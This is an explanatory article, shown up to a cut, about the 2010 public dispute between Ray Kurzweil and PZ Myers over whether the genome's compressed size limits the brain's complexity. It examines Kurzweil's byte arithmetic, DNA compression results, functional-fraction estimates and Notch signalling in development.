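# The 2010 dispute between Ray Kurzweil and PZ Myers over whether the genome limits the brain's complexity

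## What did Kurzweil and Myers disagree about in 2010?

In August 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers argued in public about how complex the human brain is and whether anyone can estimate that complexity from the size of the human genome. Kurzweil reasoned that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and that about half of this concerns the brain, so the brain's inborn design holds no more than about 25 million bytes. Myers replied that the design is not in the genome at all, because it arises as cells interact in a growing embryo. The dispute lasted less than two weeks and took place mostly on blogs. It spread through Slashdot and Gizmodo, two popular technology sites, along with a press error that dated Kurzweil's forecast about ten years too early.

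Kurzweil, born in 1948, studied at MIT with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and became known for machines that recognise patterns. His company developed software that could read printed text in any normal font, and in 1976 he unveiled a machine that read books aloud to blind people. By 2010 he was at least as well known for his forecasts. He believed that information technologies improve exponentially, so forecasts that assume steady progress are far too low. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) helped to popularise the word "singularity" for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. He expected the brain to supply the templates for such machines, so its complexity mattered to him.

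Myers teaches developmental biology at the University of Minnesota Morris and writes Pharyngula, which *Nature* listed in 2006 as the most popular blog by a scientist. He had spent years on the blog attacking creationism and pseudoscience, and he wrote about Kurzweil in the same tone, calling him a kook and comparing him to the alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra.

### Genomes, brains and bytes

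A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. DNA has two strands joined by base pairs. Each base pair can take only four forms, so a genome can be written in a four-letter alphabet. The human genome is about three billion letters long.

A bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and a byte is eight bits. Picking one of DNA's four letters takes two bits, so Kurzweil converted three billion base pairs to six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Lossless compression rewrites data in fewer bits so that anyone can recover the original exactly. It exploits repetition, for example by storing a recurring phrase once and noting where the copies go. The genome looks like a good candidate because some of its sequences recur, with small variations, hundreds of thousands of times.

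Some stretches of DNA, called genes, contain the instructions for making proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Proteins perform most of a cell's functions, from holding it together to carrying signals. Other stretches of DNA act as switches that turn genes on or off depending on which molecules are present. Nearly every cell in a body has the same genome, and a liver cell differs from a brain cell largely because different genes are switched on.

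A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals, and a synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. In *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, the journalist Priya Ganapati wrote that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses. That is more than 70,000 synapses for every base pair in the genome, so DNA can't list the connections one by one, and neither Kurzweil nor Myers thought it did.

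Development, the process by which a fertilised egg grows into an organism, links the genome to the brain. The egg divides, and the new cells send one another chemical signals that turn genes on or off, so that cells become different from their neighbours. Young neurons then travel to their places, grow long fibres and form synapses, many of which they later lose. At each step, a cell's behaviour depends on both its genes and its surroundings. Much of the dispute between Kurzweil and Myers is about how to count the information in this process.

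### The talk and the press report

Kurzweil had been using the genome argument well before August. In a June 2010 talk, *The Power of Hierarchical Thinking*, he aimed it at a critic who had written that simulating a brain would take a trillion lines of code. (Notes on the talk from IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technology, name the critic as the science writer John Horgan and give the figure as a quadrillion.) Kurzweil asked where all those lines were supposed to be and said the compressed genome would correspond to perhaps half a million. He predicted a working simulation of the brain in 2029 and presented himself as more cautious than the head of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue on a computer, who had named 2018.

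Henry Markram led that project. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, an April 2010 Scientific American article by Terry Sejnowski, quoted Markram's 2009 announcement that a human brain could be built "in 10 years". Sejnowski, who ran a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, also noted that the US National Academy of Engineering had chosen reverse-engineering the brain as one of its grand challenges in 2008. So the goal had respectable backers, and at least one neuroscientist was promising it sooner than Kurzweil was.

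In mid-August Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Ganapati covered the talk for *Wired*, and Gizmodo republished her article. She opened by saying that reverse-engineering the brain might be only a decade away, and the headline gave the year as 2020.

Further down, Ganapati quoted Kurzweil as saying that the objective was "not necessarily to build a grand simulation"; he wanted to understand the brain's principle of operation. She then reported that Sejnowski agreed with Kurzweil that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the human brain. The genome arithmetic followed, to explain the million figure, and it began with a sentence in Ganapati's own words: "The design of the brain is in the genome." A reader going through these passages in that order could easily conclude that Kurzweil planned to decode the genome and write the simulation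 from it.

### Myers's post and Kurzweil's reply

Myers had not heard Kurzweil's talk and worked from Ganapati's article. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, published on 17 August, he copied out the passage from Sejnowski's remark to the million lines of code. He identified the sentence about the design being in the genome as Kurzweil's fundamental premise and called it "utterly false". He told his readers that by reverse-engineering Kurzweil meant writing software that simulates all the functions of the brain. He did not quote the remark about the grand simulation, and his excerpt ended just before the sentence in which Kurzweil said that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it.

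The post makes two objections. The first is that the genome contains only molecular tools and some conditional logic that lets cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain takes shape through the interactions that follow. Myers told programmers that the genome is the data and the growth of the organism is the program. His second objection is that anyone who starts from the genome has to simulate all of development to get a brain, when biologists could not yet predict how a single protein folds, let alone what it does among tens of thousands of others. This second objection does not apply to Kurzweil if he never proposed to start from the genome, but he would still have to answer the first.

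In a note he added to his post after Kurzweil's defenders turned up, Myers wrote that he saw no problem in principle with replicating the brain artificially. But he thought Kurzweil underestimated the difficulty, and he called the timeline absurd.

By the early hours of 18 August, readers on the discussion site MetaFilter were arguing about both articles. The thread, *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), opened with a link to the press report under a headline that ended in "2030", so somebody had probably already corrected the date. But one commenter still complained that Kurzweil was predicting "just 10 more years", and Gizmodo's copies of the two articles still give 2020. Unlike Myers, another commenter, zippy, read the genome argument as a rough upper limit on how much information a brain-like program would need. Two days later, Kurzweil explained that he had meant something similar.

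The source of the headline's 2020 date is unclear. In June, Kurzweil had given the date as 2029. If he spoke in August of the end of the 2020s, a slip from "the 2020s" to "2020" could explain the headline, but that is a guess.

Kurzweil replied on 20 August, and Myers reproduced the main passages a day later in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. Kurzweil corrected the date to two decades and stated the forecast more narrowly than the headline had, saying that people would by then understand the brain's basic principles of operation. He wrote that he had mentioned the genome in "a completely different context", as one of several reasons to think that the brain's design is simpler than talk of trillions of lines of code suggests. His argument came from information theory, the mathematics of how many bits it takes to specify something, and he had never offered it as a method for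 reaching that understanding.

Kurzweil did not take back the arithmetic. His reply gave the same figures that Ganapati had printed, 800 million bytes reduced to about 50 million, so she had reported him correctly on this point. Her sentence about the design of the brain also seems to have been a fair paraphrase. According to the IEET notes on the June talk, Kurzweil said that the genome encodes everything in the human brain, which is, if anything, a stronger claim. But Ganapati's article lost the purpose of the argument. Kurzweil was using the genome to set an upper limit on the brain's complexity, while her article made it look like the raw material for a simulation.

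### What was left after the clarification

Kurzweil's reply did not end the dispute, because Myers had objected to more than the supposed method. In his post of 21 August, Myers grudgingly accepted the clarification, writing that Kurzweil was now "at least clearly stating" that decoding the genome would not generate the information needed. He dismissed the corrected date, saying that he had never made an issue of the timescale, which is hard to reconcile with his own note calling it absurd. He then again rejected Kurzweil's inference that the genome limits the brain's complexity.

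Myers gave a more precise reason than any in his first post. He argued that if a seed of information starts a process, and later activities and interactions add more information, then measuring the seed gives no upper limit on the complexity of the result. He compared this to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems, games and Microsoft Word must need very little information, even though a perfect copy of the processor would not include the software.

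Kurzweil had also pointed to repetition in the brain. The cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement, contains a module of four types of neuron that repeats, by his count, about ten billion times, and the cortex has a more complicated module that repeats about a billion times. A short description can cover a lot of tissue if most of it is alike. Myers agreed that the same kinds of cell recur, but wrote that each cell also differs from its neighbours in shape and connections, and that these differences matter and are not in the genome. He also complained that Kurzweil's forecast included no measure of how much scientists already knew about the brain or how much remained to be learned, relied on the word "exponential" as if it settled the question, and still did not explain how the reverse-engineering would be done.

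Two days later, the neurologist Steven Novella tried to clarify the dispute in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) by separating two questions. The first was whether one can reverse-engineer a brain by examining the genome, and both men said no. The second was how much the genome reveals about the brain's complexity, and they still disagreed about that. This distinction is right, but Novella went too far when he added that nobody was arguing that the design of the brain is in the genome. Kurzweil was arguing that, in the sense that the genome supplies the information in the design. On the second question, Novella was closer to Myers, though he thought Myers was too harsh.

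Novella also raised the role of experience in brain development, which Myers had barely touched. Kurzweil's reply had limited the claim to the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Novella answered that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language. If so, it is not obvious where the inherited design stops and the effects of experience begin.

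By this point the two men were disputing at least four claims, and an argument about one of them often passed for an argument about another:

- The byte count. This is a claim about the genome alone: how far three billion base pairs shrink under lossless compression, and what share of the result has to do with the brain. Myers called Kurzweil's calculations wrong, but his examples concern what proteins do, and he offered no figure to replace the 50 million bytes.
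- The genome bound. Call the features of a brain that inheritance fixes its innate design. The genome bound is the claim that this design holds no more information than the genome, apart from small inherited extras such as molecules already present in the egg. The byte count could be perfectly accurate and the bound false, if development adds information that neither the genome nor those extras supply. Myers's remark about the seed is aimed here.
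- The part played by experience. A brain also contains what it has learned, and Kurzweil never claimed that this fits in 25 million bytes. His comment to Ganapati about training implies that it has to come from somewhere else. The disagreement is over how much experience adds, and whether it only fills in a finished design or helps to make the design.
- The timetable. Kurzweil wanted his audience to believe that a brain with a short description is a brain that scientists can understand fairly soon. Myers's proteins count against this more than they count against the genome bound, because a protein with a very short sequence can still take years of experiments to understand. Someone could accept the 25 million bytes and the genome bound and still expect the work to take a century.

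## Does the brain's design fit in 25 million bytes?

The byte count is the easiest of the four claims to check, because doing so takes only arithmetic, some facts about DNA and a compression program. Kurzweil's starting figure is sound. His reduction to 50 million bytes doesn't work as he described it, because lossless compression programs don't get a genome close to that size. But discarding the DNA that appears to do nothing, which is a different operation, gives a number not far from his.

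### The sum

As Ganapati reported it, the calculation runs like this:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each takes 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits.
2. Six billion bits are 750 million bytes. Kurzweil said about 800 million.
3. Removing redundancies and applying lossless compression leaves about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
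5. Twenty-five million bytes correspond to a million lines of code.

The difference between 750 and 800 million bytes matters little. The genome is slightly longer than 3 billion letters. *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (Laud, Menghani and Keralapura, 2020) puts it at 3.1 billion, which makes 775 million bytes, and Kurzweil seems to have rounded up. Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds only a few million bytes.

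Step 3 makes the largest reduction, shrinking the genome sixteenfold. People who compress DNA usually report their results in bits per base, the average number of bits each letter takes up in the compressed file. Without compression, each letter takes 2 bits. For Kurzweil's step to hold, a compression program would have to reach about 0.13 bits per base, which is 50 million bytes spread over 3 billion letters.

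Ganapati did not explain the conversion into lines of code, but it implies 25 bytes a line. In June Kurzweil had equated the whole compressed genome with about half a million lines. If he was already using 50 million bytes then, that is 100 bytes a line, four times the figure implied two months later. The conversion also compares the genome's size after compression with lines of ordinary source code, which typically compresses several times over. If the code were compressed too, 25 million bytes would hold several million lines. That is still far less than a trillion, so correcting the mistake does not support the critic Kurzweil was answering.

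Sejnowski's agreement gives this argument only limited support. Ganapati paraphrased it in one sentence, which covered only the million lines of code, and she attributed the arithmetic to Kurzweil alone. A neuroscientist could accept a million lines for reasons unrelated to the genome, for instance because he thinks the cortex uses the same circuit repeatedly.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had made a similar argument three years earlier in a plenary lecture at the February 2007 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Dharmendra Modha, the IBM researcher whose hardware estimates Ganapati later quoted, wrote about the lecture in *Google and AI*. Modha (2007) reported Page's guess that the brain's algorithms are not all that complicated and that AI would come from a great deal of computation. Page based this guess on the size of human DNA. In *Google Founder*,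 a transcript of the lecture video, he puts the DNA at "about 600 megabytes compressed", smaller than Linux or Windows, and adds that this covers "booting up your brain".

Page's figure is twelve times Kurzweil's. It works out at 1.6 bits per base, so Page was assuming that compression removes about a fifth of the genome, while Kurzweil assumed it removes well over nine-tenths. Page also didn't set aside a share for the rest of the body. An operating system of 600 million bytes is large, but people do write software of that size. The two men drew much the same conclusion from very different figures, which suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure.

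### Where the 50 million came from

Kurzweil had been giving figures for the size of the compressed genome for about a decade, and they varied widely. In 2001, replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he wrote that the genome held only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) put the figure at 12 million. (The printed text also equates six billion bits with "eight hundred billion bytes", presumably a slip for million.) *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gave a range of 30 to 100 million. He repeated this range in a talk (Kurzweil, 2006) and raised the lower end to 50 million in another (Kurzweil, 2007).

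| Year | Compressed genome, in bytes | Bits per base |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 23 million | 0.06 |
| 2002 | 12 million | 0.03 |
| 2005 and 2006 | 30 to 100 million | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| 2007 | 50 to 100 million | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| 2010 | 50 million | 0.13 |

In his 2006 talk, Kurzweil introduced his range with the words "Consider that the design of the brain is in the genome", so the sentence Myers attacked in Ganapati's article was very close to Kurzweil's own wording.

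An endnote to the 2005 book shows how Kurzweil got his range. He took two routes.

The first estimate starts from the genome's 800 million bytes. Kurzweil cited a 2001 paper by Hisahiko Sato and colleagues as evidence that standard compression can cut genetic data by 90%. That leaves 80 million bytes, from which he wrote that the full genome could be perfectly reconstructed. He then turned to the DNA that does not code for proteins, more than 98% of the total, and thought a shorter algorithm could probably do the same job. He admitted that it was too early to say how much shorter, and chose a range of 30 to 100 million bytes. He explained that only the top part of this range assumes compression alone.

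So by Kurzweil's own account, lossless compression reduces the genome to 80 million bytes, and getting to 50 million requires replacing stretches of it with a different description that has the same effect. He knew the difference, since he defined lossless compression correctly in another endnote in the same book. By 2007 he was crediting his figure to lossless compression "and knowledge of the structure of the genome", and Ganapati's report leaves out the knowledge of the structure too.

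Kurzweil's second route builds the number up from the genes:

- He took 26,000 protein-coding genes with an average of 3,000 useful bases each, which makes 78 million bases, or about 20 million bytes.
- Cells read these bases in groups of three. There are 64 possible groups, but they stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many groups are synonyms. Distinguishing 64 things takes 6 bits and distinguishing 21 takes about 4.4, a saving of roughly 27%. That leaves about 15 million bytes.
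- He guessed that ordinary compression would bring this below 12 million.
- He assumed that the DNA that controls the genes holds about as much again, which gives 24 million in all.

These steps may also explain Kurzweil's earlier figures. The 2002 figure of 12 million matches the protein-coding half of this sum, and the 2001 figure of 23 million is close to the total, though Kurzweil did not say he reached either figure this way.

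This route isn't lossless either. The amino acid sequence is enough to rebuild the protein but not the DNA, since it doesn't show which synonymous codons the cell used. The last step is weaker still, because Kurzweil gave no source for the idea that the controlling DNA holds as much information as the protein-coding DNA, and half of the total depends on that idea.

The first route depends on the 90% cut, which may reflect a simple confusion about the starting size. A text file stores each letter of DNA as an 8-bit character. Storing each letter in 2 bits instead reduces the size by 75% before any compression, and papers on the subject often include this saving in their percentages. *DNA Lossless Differential Compression Algorithm based on Similarity of Genomic Sequence Database* (2011), for example, equates 1.74 bits per base with a reduction of 78%. Compared with 2-bit storage, the reduction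 is 13%.

Kurzweil's figure of 800 million bytes already includes the saving from storing each base in two bits. If Sato and colleagues measured their 90% reduction against a text file with one byte per base, it would shrink 3 billion bytes to 300 million, and Kurzweil counted the 75% saving from two-bit storage twice. He doesn't specify their baseline in his endnote. But cutting 800 million bytes by 90% would require about 0.2 bits per base, and nobody who compresses single genomes reports anything close to that.

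### What compression programs do to DNA

Ordinary compression programs do badly on DNA. Gzip, one of the most common, relies on exact repetition, which works well on English because the same words recur with the same spelling. Matsumoto, Sadakane and Imai (2000) reported in *Biological Sequence Compression Algorithms* that DNA sequences compressed with gzip and similar programs take up more space than they would if each base were simply stored in two bits.

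In *Reference Based Genome Compression*, Chern, Ochoa and colleagues (2012) give the example of James Watson's whole genome, which took up 2,991 million bytes as text. Gzip reduced it to 834.8 million bytes, or about 2.2 bits per base. Storing each base in two bits would have taken about 750 million bytes.

Specialised programs compress DNA better because they look for the kinds of pattern that DNA has. In *A Compression Algorithm for DNA Sequences and Its Applications in Genome Comparison*, Chen, Kwong and Li (1999) presented a program that searches for approximate repeats, which are stretches that resemble an earlier stretch without matching it exactly. It compressed the standard test sequences more than other programs of the time did, and they concluded that approximate repeats are one of the main hidden regularities in DNA.

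The gains since then have been modest. Besides the result of 1.74 bits per base, the 2011 paper on differential compression lists a program that got below 1.56 in its best case. Silva's program GeCo3, which uses a neural network to combine the predictions of many specialised DNA models, improved on its predecessor by 2.4% to 7.1% on five collections of sequences. In 2026, most of the best scores in Wizwand's *lossless genomics data compression*, an automatically compiled list of records, are between about 1.65 and 1.95 bits per base. The list is a weak source and its scores are mostly for other species, but they agree with the other results.

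Human DNA has many repeats, so it may compress a little better than the average genome on such a list. At 1.6 to 1.9 bits per base, it would take up 600 to about 700 million bytes. Page's 600 million is therefore a fair estimate for a losslessly compressed human genome, and Kurzweil's 50 million is too low by a factor of about twelve.

In Kurzweil's defence, a compression program can't rule out a shorter description than the one it finds. For example, gzip finds no pattern in the digits of pi, although a few lines of code can generate as many of them as anyone wants. The genome may also have a pattern that nobody has thought to look for, though this seems unlikely for most of it.

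That example is Alu, a sequence about 300 letters long that has copied itself throughout the genome. Kurzweil mentioned it in 2001, 2005 and 2007 to show the genome's redundancy. If the copies were identical, he would be right that they add almost nothing to the genome's compressed size.

But the copies are not identical. Most were inserted tens of millions of years ago, and each has collected its own mutations since. Suppose one copy differs from the standard version in 30 of its 300 letters, a realistic amount for an old copy. A lossless program needs about 140 bits to record which 30 places differ, and nearly 50 more to record which of the three other letters is at each place. The total is close to 190 bits, before counting any missing or extra letters, compared with 600 bits to write the copy out in full. The program therefore saves about two-thirds on this stretch, far less than it would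 save on a perfect copy.

These mutations are also the reason to doubt that a hidden pattern would allow the whole genome to be compressed to 50 million bytes. Each is a copying error that occurred by chance in some ancestor's cells, so no formula could generate the full list.

Even if the genome's repeats were perfect copies, compressing them would not have shrunk it enough. In 2007 Kurzweil said that the Alu sequence is repeated 300,000 times. At 300 letters each, that is 90 million letters, or 3% of the genome. Biologists now count more than a million copies, which make up about 10% of the genome, so deleting them all would still leave 90%. Repeats of all kinds make up roughly half of the genome. Even if they took up no space, the other half would still need some 375 million bytes at two bits a letter.

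### Why some genome files are tiny

Two lossless compression results are less than a sixth of Kurzweil's 50 million bytes, and they appear to vindicate him. Chern and colleagues compressed Watson's genome to 6.99 million bytes. Laud and colleagues started from DNAzip, a program that stores a human genome in about 4 million bytes, and saved a further 11%.

The programs do this by storing only the differences between one person's genome and a reference genome, a standard human sequence that the recipient already has. Two people's genomes differ by less than 1%, so the list of differences is short. But someone without the reference can't reconstruct the genome from the 4 million bytes.

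Publishers do something similar when they correct an encyclopaedia by printing a slip of errata. The slip may fit on one page and, together with the old edition, fully determine the new one, but its length doesn't measure how much information the encyclopaedia contains. Likewise, the 4 million bytes measure how much one human differs from another, which has little to do with how much information it takes to specify a human. If the reference were an identical twin, the file would shrink to almost nothing, even though both twins would be as complex as before.

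The same effect produces very low scores in bits per base when a file contains many similar genomes. *Human mitochondrial genome compression using machine learning techniques* provides an example. Mitochondria are parts of the cell that have a small genome of their own, of about 16,600 letters. The best program in the paper's comparison stored a hundred of these genomes at 0.03 bits per base, while gzip needed 1.45. The best program's file comes to roughly 6,200 bytes. A single mitochondrial genome, packed at two bits a letter, takes about 4,100 bytes. So the first genome accounts for most of the file, and the other ninety-nine add very little because they are nearly the same.

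Raw data from sequencing machines can be misleading in a similar way. The machines read a genome in short overlapping pieces, and they read every part many times to catch errors. *Large-scale compression of genomic sequence databases with the Burrows-Wheeler transform* (2012) reports compressing 135.3 billion letters of human data to 8.2 billion bytes, less than half a bit per letter. But these data cover the genome about 45 times, so the compressed file is still eleven times the size of one genome packed at two bits per letter.

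### Counting only the DNA that matters

A better argument for a number like 50 million bytes uses the functional fraction instead of compression. The functional fraction is the share of the genome whose exact sequence matters to the organism. If the rest could be almost anything without changing the organism, it is reasonable to leave it out of an estimate of the design and multiply 750 million bytes by the functional fraction.

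Biologists estimate this fraction mainly by comparing species. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but animals with a change to a letter that matters tend to leave fewer descendants, so the change disappears. Other changes accumulate. A stretch of DNA that has stayed much the same in humans, mice and dogs therefore probably has a function.

The blog post *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* uses figures from a 2013 paper by the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and colleagues. Less than 2% of human DNA codes for proteins, and another 3% to 13% has changed more slowly than the rest. Together these make up about 5% to 15% of the genome. The post estimates that at most 10% to 15% is likely to matter, which is 75 to 115 million bytes. At 5%, it would be about 38 million.

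Kurzweil's 50 million bytes corresponds to a functional fraction of 6.7%, within this range, so he may have been roughly right about the amount of sequence that matters, though not for the reason he gave. The same figures count against his second route, which assumed that the protein-coding sequence and the other sequence that matters held equal amounts of information. If 2% of the genome codes for proteins and another 3% to 13% matters in some other way, the second group is 1.5 to 6.5 times the size of the first.

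The main dispute over the 5% to 15% figure has been about what counts as "functional". In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the activity of human DNA, announced that about 80% of the genome had some biochemical function, and Graur and colleagues wrote their paper to attack this claim. ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, for example, the cell copies it or a protein attaches to it. Both can happen to DNA that nothing depends on. With ENCODE's definition, the multiplication gives 600 million bytes, as much as lossless compression does. But an estimate of design should count only DNA where a change in the sequence would make a difference to the animal, and comparing species comes much closer to measuring that.

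Comparing species tends to miss DNA that became important only recently, in the human line, and some of that DNA may well affect the brain. It also reveals little about DNA that has to be present, perhaps to keep two other stretches a certain distance apart, but whose letters can vary. Such a spacer takes only a few bits to describe, since only its length matters. On the other hand, two bits a letter is an overestimate for many functional stretches, because some of their letters can change without harm. These errors partly offset one another, but the estimate still supports only a rough range, from some tens of millions of bytes to perhaps a little over a hundred million.

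This method is not lossless, because it discards at least 85% of the letters and nobody could recover them from what remains. Anyone can check a lossless compression by decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. A claim about the functional fraction, however, predicts that an embryo would still grow into a normal person with a normal brain if the discarded letters were replaced with others. The comparisons between species make this plausible, but no one has tried it, and it could be wrong in places that matter.

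People who write about this often don't distinguish compressing the genome from deleting its nonfunctional parts. The blog post *How inspirational are the information systems of biology?* starts with a genome of 750 million bytes and says that if much of it serves no useful purpose, "we could compress it to 60MB". That is a fair estimate of the functional part, but most of the saving comes from deletion rather than compression.

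Kurzweil himself was not in a good position to argue this way. In the 2005 endnote and again in 2007, he rejected the label "junk DNA" because the non-coding DNA affects which genes are active. He needed this DNA to matter yet contain almost no information. Both can be true of it as a whole if a small part controls the genes and the rest is idle, but then most of it is junk.

### Half for the brain

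Kurzweil next assigned half of the compressed genome to the brain, without giving a source. In 2005 he had written that the brain accounts for "the majority" of the information, also without a source, and by 2010 he had changed this to "about half".

One might try to check the share against surveys of gene expression, which measure how active genes are in different tissues. These surveys usually find that around four-fifths of protein-coding genes are active somewhere in the brain, and that perhaps one in seven or eight are markedly more active there than in other organs. Applied to 50 million bytes, the first proportion gives about 40 million for the brain, and the second gives 6 or 7 million.

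Neither count is quite the one Kurzweil wanted. Many of the genes in the first group do routine jobs that every cell needs, such as releasing energy from sugar. No brain could grow without them, but it seems odd to count them as part of the brain's design. The second group omits genes that help lay out the brain but are just as active in the limbs or the gut. Both counts also cover only protein-coding genes, although most of the DNA that matters lies outside those genes. Surveys of adult tissue also miss genes that are active for only a few days in the embryo.

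A more fundamental problem is that the genome isn't divided into a brain part and a body part, because the same gene can help build both. The brain could need 80% of the functional DNA and the rest of the body 90%, since most of it would be used by both. Calling the brain's share "half" only makes sense if the two shares have to add up to 100%.

Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend on this step. He wanted an upper limit, and the part of the genome that concerns the brain can't be larger than the whole genome. He could have kept the figure of 50 million bytes, or used the 75 to 115 million from the functional fraction, and said that the brain's share is at most that. The limit would be a few times higher, but he would not have had to guess. Myers next disputed whether any figure of this sort limits the brain's complexity, an objection that a more accurate figure would not resolve.

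### Humans and chimpanzees

The physicist Michael Nielsen made a related calculation in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He wrote that the human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs out of 3 billion, which makes 250 million bits at two bits each. Nielsen said no one knows what fraction of that difference concerns the brain, so he took half "for the sake of argument". That leaves 125 million bits, or a little under 16 million bytes.

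Nielsen converted this into English, which carries about one bit of information per letter because so much of it is predictable. The result is 125 million letters, or 25 million words, about thirty times the length of the King James Bible. He wrote that perhaps no single person could grasp that much, but a group of specialists might. He compared it with a crude description of every connection in a brain, which would need about 70 quadrillion bits at ten numbers per connection, over half a billion times as many.

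Nielsen's 16 million bytes and Kurzweil's 25 million are similar figures for different things. Kurzweil tried to measure everything the genome contributes to a human brain. Nielsen measured the changes needed to turn a chimpanzee's genome into a human's. Like the 4-million-byte genome files, his figure covers only the differences from a reference genome, in this case the chimpanzee's, so those bytes can't be used to reconstruct a human genome without it.

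Nielsen acknowledged that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what they share with humans. In that case, the 125 million bits would describe a minor upgrade. He guessed instead that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the part that differs, though he called this view "conventional human chauvinism" and offered little evidence for it.

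The estimate of 125 million bits could be too low or too high for the difference between the two brains. Two bits can specify which letter a human has at a given place, but not where in the genome that place is, and a complete list of changes would need both. On the other hand, most of the 125 million differences have probably never had any effect. If the functional fraction among them is no higher than in the genome as a whole, at most 15% of them do anything, and Nielsen's 250 million bits for the entire body shrink to fewer than 40 million.

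Studies of gene activity also suggest that the difference may be small. In another endnote to the 2005 book, Kurzweil described a 2003 comparison of the cerebral cortex in humans, chimpanzees and rhesus macaques. It found differences in the activity of only 91 genes associated with brain organisation and cognition, and 90% of these differences were increases in activity. A gene can become more active because a few letters change in the nearby DNA that controls it, so such a difference may take very little DNA to specify. It may also have large effects on the brain, and their size can't be inferred from the number of letters that changed.

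## What did Myers's biology show?

Myers was right that the genome contains no blueprint for the brain and that a protein's sequence reveals little about what the protein does. But much of his first post argues against simulating a brain from DNA, which Kurzweil had not proposed, and only a small part addresses whether the genome limits the brain's complexity.

### Tools and conditional logic

Myers saw molecular tools in the genome, "wrapped up in bits of conditional logic". The tools are proteins, and the logic is the DNA that switches genes on and off, a little like a line of code that begins with "if". Proteins made by other genes operate these switches, and signals from outside the cell can turn those genes on or off. What a cell does next therefore depends on what it was doing before and on what its neighbours are doing.

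Myers concluded that nobody could derive a brain from its protein sequences alone, because how those sequences are used depends on the environment and on the history of a few hundred billion cells. He therefore described the genome to programmers as the data and development as the program.

Myers's comparison of the genome to data is awkward because he had just described part of it as conditional logic, which sounds more like a program, and his definition of the program includes the genome's regulatory parts. A programmer could just as well call the genome the program and the cell the machine that runs it. Neither label determines how much information the genome holds. The underlying biology is sound, though, since the sequence has no effect without cells to act on it.

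### How neighbouring cells become different

Notch signalling is a good example of the interactions Myers had in mind. Notch is a protein in the cell's outer membrane, and it lets a cell respond to the cells that touch it. Bocci, Onuchic and Jolly (2020), in *Understanding the Principles of Pattern Formation Driven by Notch Signaling*, describe how it makes two neighbours take different fates:

1. One cell has a protein called Delta on its surface. Delta binds to Notch on the cell next to it.
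2. Both cells pull on the joined proteins. The pull exposes a part of Notch that was shielded, and enzymes cut it.
3. The inner piece of Notch comes loose and travels to the receiving cell's nucleus, where the DNA is.
4. There it turns on genes whose proteins reduce the cell's own production of Delta.
5. With less Delta, the receiving cell signals back more weakly, so the sending cell keeps producing Delta.

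A small initial difference can grow this way until one cell has plenty of Delta and its neighbour has very little. Biologists call this lateral inhibition. The usual model of step 4 has a simple formula. If *N* is the amount of loose Notch in a cell, the cell produces Delta at the rate

*K* × (1 + λ(*N*/*S*)ⁿ) / (1 + (*N*/*S*)ⁿ)

Here *K* is the rate of Delta production without any signal, *S* is a threshold, λ is the factor by which a very strong signal multiplies the rate, and n sets how abruptly the rate changes near the threshold. If λ is 0.1 and n is 4, a cell with half the threshold amount of loose Notch produces Delta at 95% of *K*, and a cell with twice the threshold amount produces it at 15%. A fourfold difference in signal becomes a sixfold difference in Delta production, which feeds into the next round.

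In fruit fly embryos, this process helps decide which cells become neural. *Mathematical modeling of Notch dynamics in Drosophila neural development* gives the standard account, in which every cell in a cluster can become neural, but only one does and the rest become skin. Each neural cell stops its neighbours from becoming neural, so neural cells end up scattered among skin cells. Mice use the same mechanism. According to *Cleaved Delta like 1 intracellular domain regulates neural development*, mouse cells with active Notch keep dividing or become glia, the nervous system's supporting cells.

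In *Notch mediated lateral inhibition is shaped by morphological differences*, Richa, Roussos and colleagues (2026) tested the long-held assumption that the cells in a fly cluster start out equal and that chance determines which one becomes the neuroblast, the cell that goes on to produce neurons. They filmed live embryos in which a fluorescent spot appeared wherever a cell was copying a gene that Notch turns on. The future neuroblast never showed a spot, even before spots appeared in its neighbours. When the researchers destroyed it with a laser, the gene's activity in the adjacent cells fell within five or six minutes. Destroying one of the neighbours had no such effect.

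So something had favoured the future neuroblast before the signalling began. The amounts of Notch and Delta were about the same at all the contacts. But the future neuroblast had, on average, a smaller outer surface than the other cells in its cluster, and its contacts were under more tension. Richa and colleagues suggest that the extra tension makes its Delta more effective. They put this idea into a computer model, which reproduced about 25 minutes of development from a size difference close to the measured one. When the simulation ran longer, extra cells began to behave like neuroblasts, so the model is missing something that restrains them in the embryo.

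This supports Myers's view of development. Shape and mechanical force affect a cell's fate, and a mechanism that biologists have studied for decades could still surprise them in 2026. But it also fits Kurzweil's argument, because the fly doesn't need a separate instruction for each pair of cells. The same few genes work the same way wherever cells touch.

### RHEB and FABP7

To show what Kurzweil was up against, Myers picked two proteins that play a part in the human brain.

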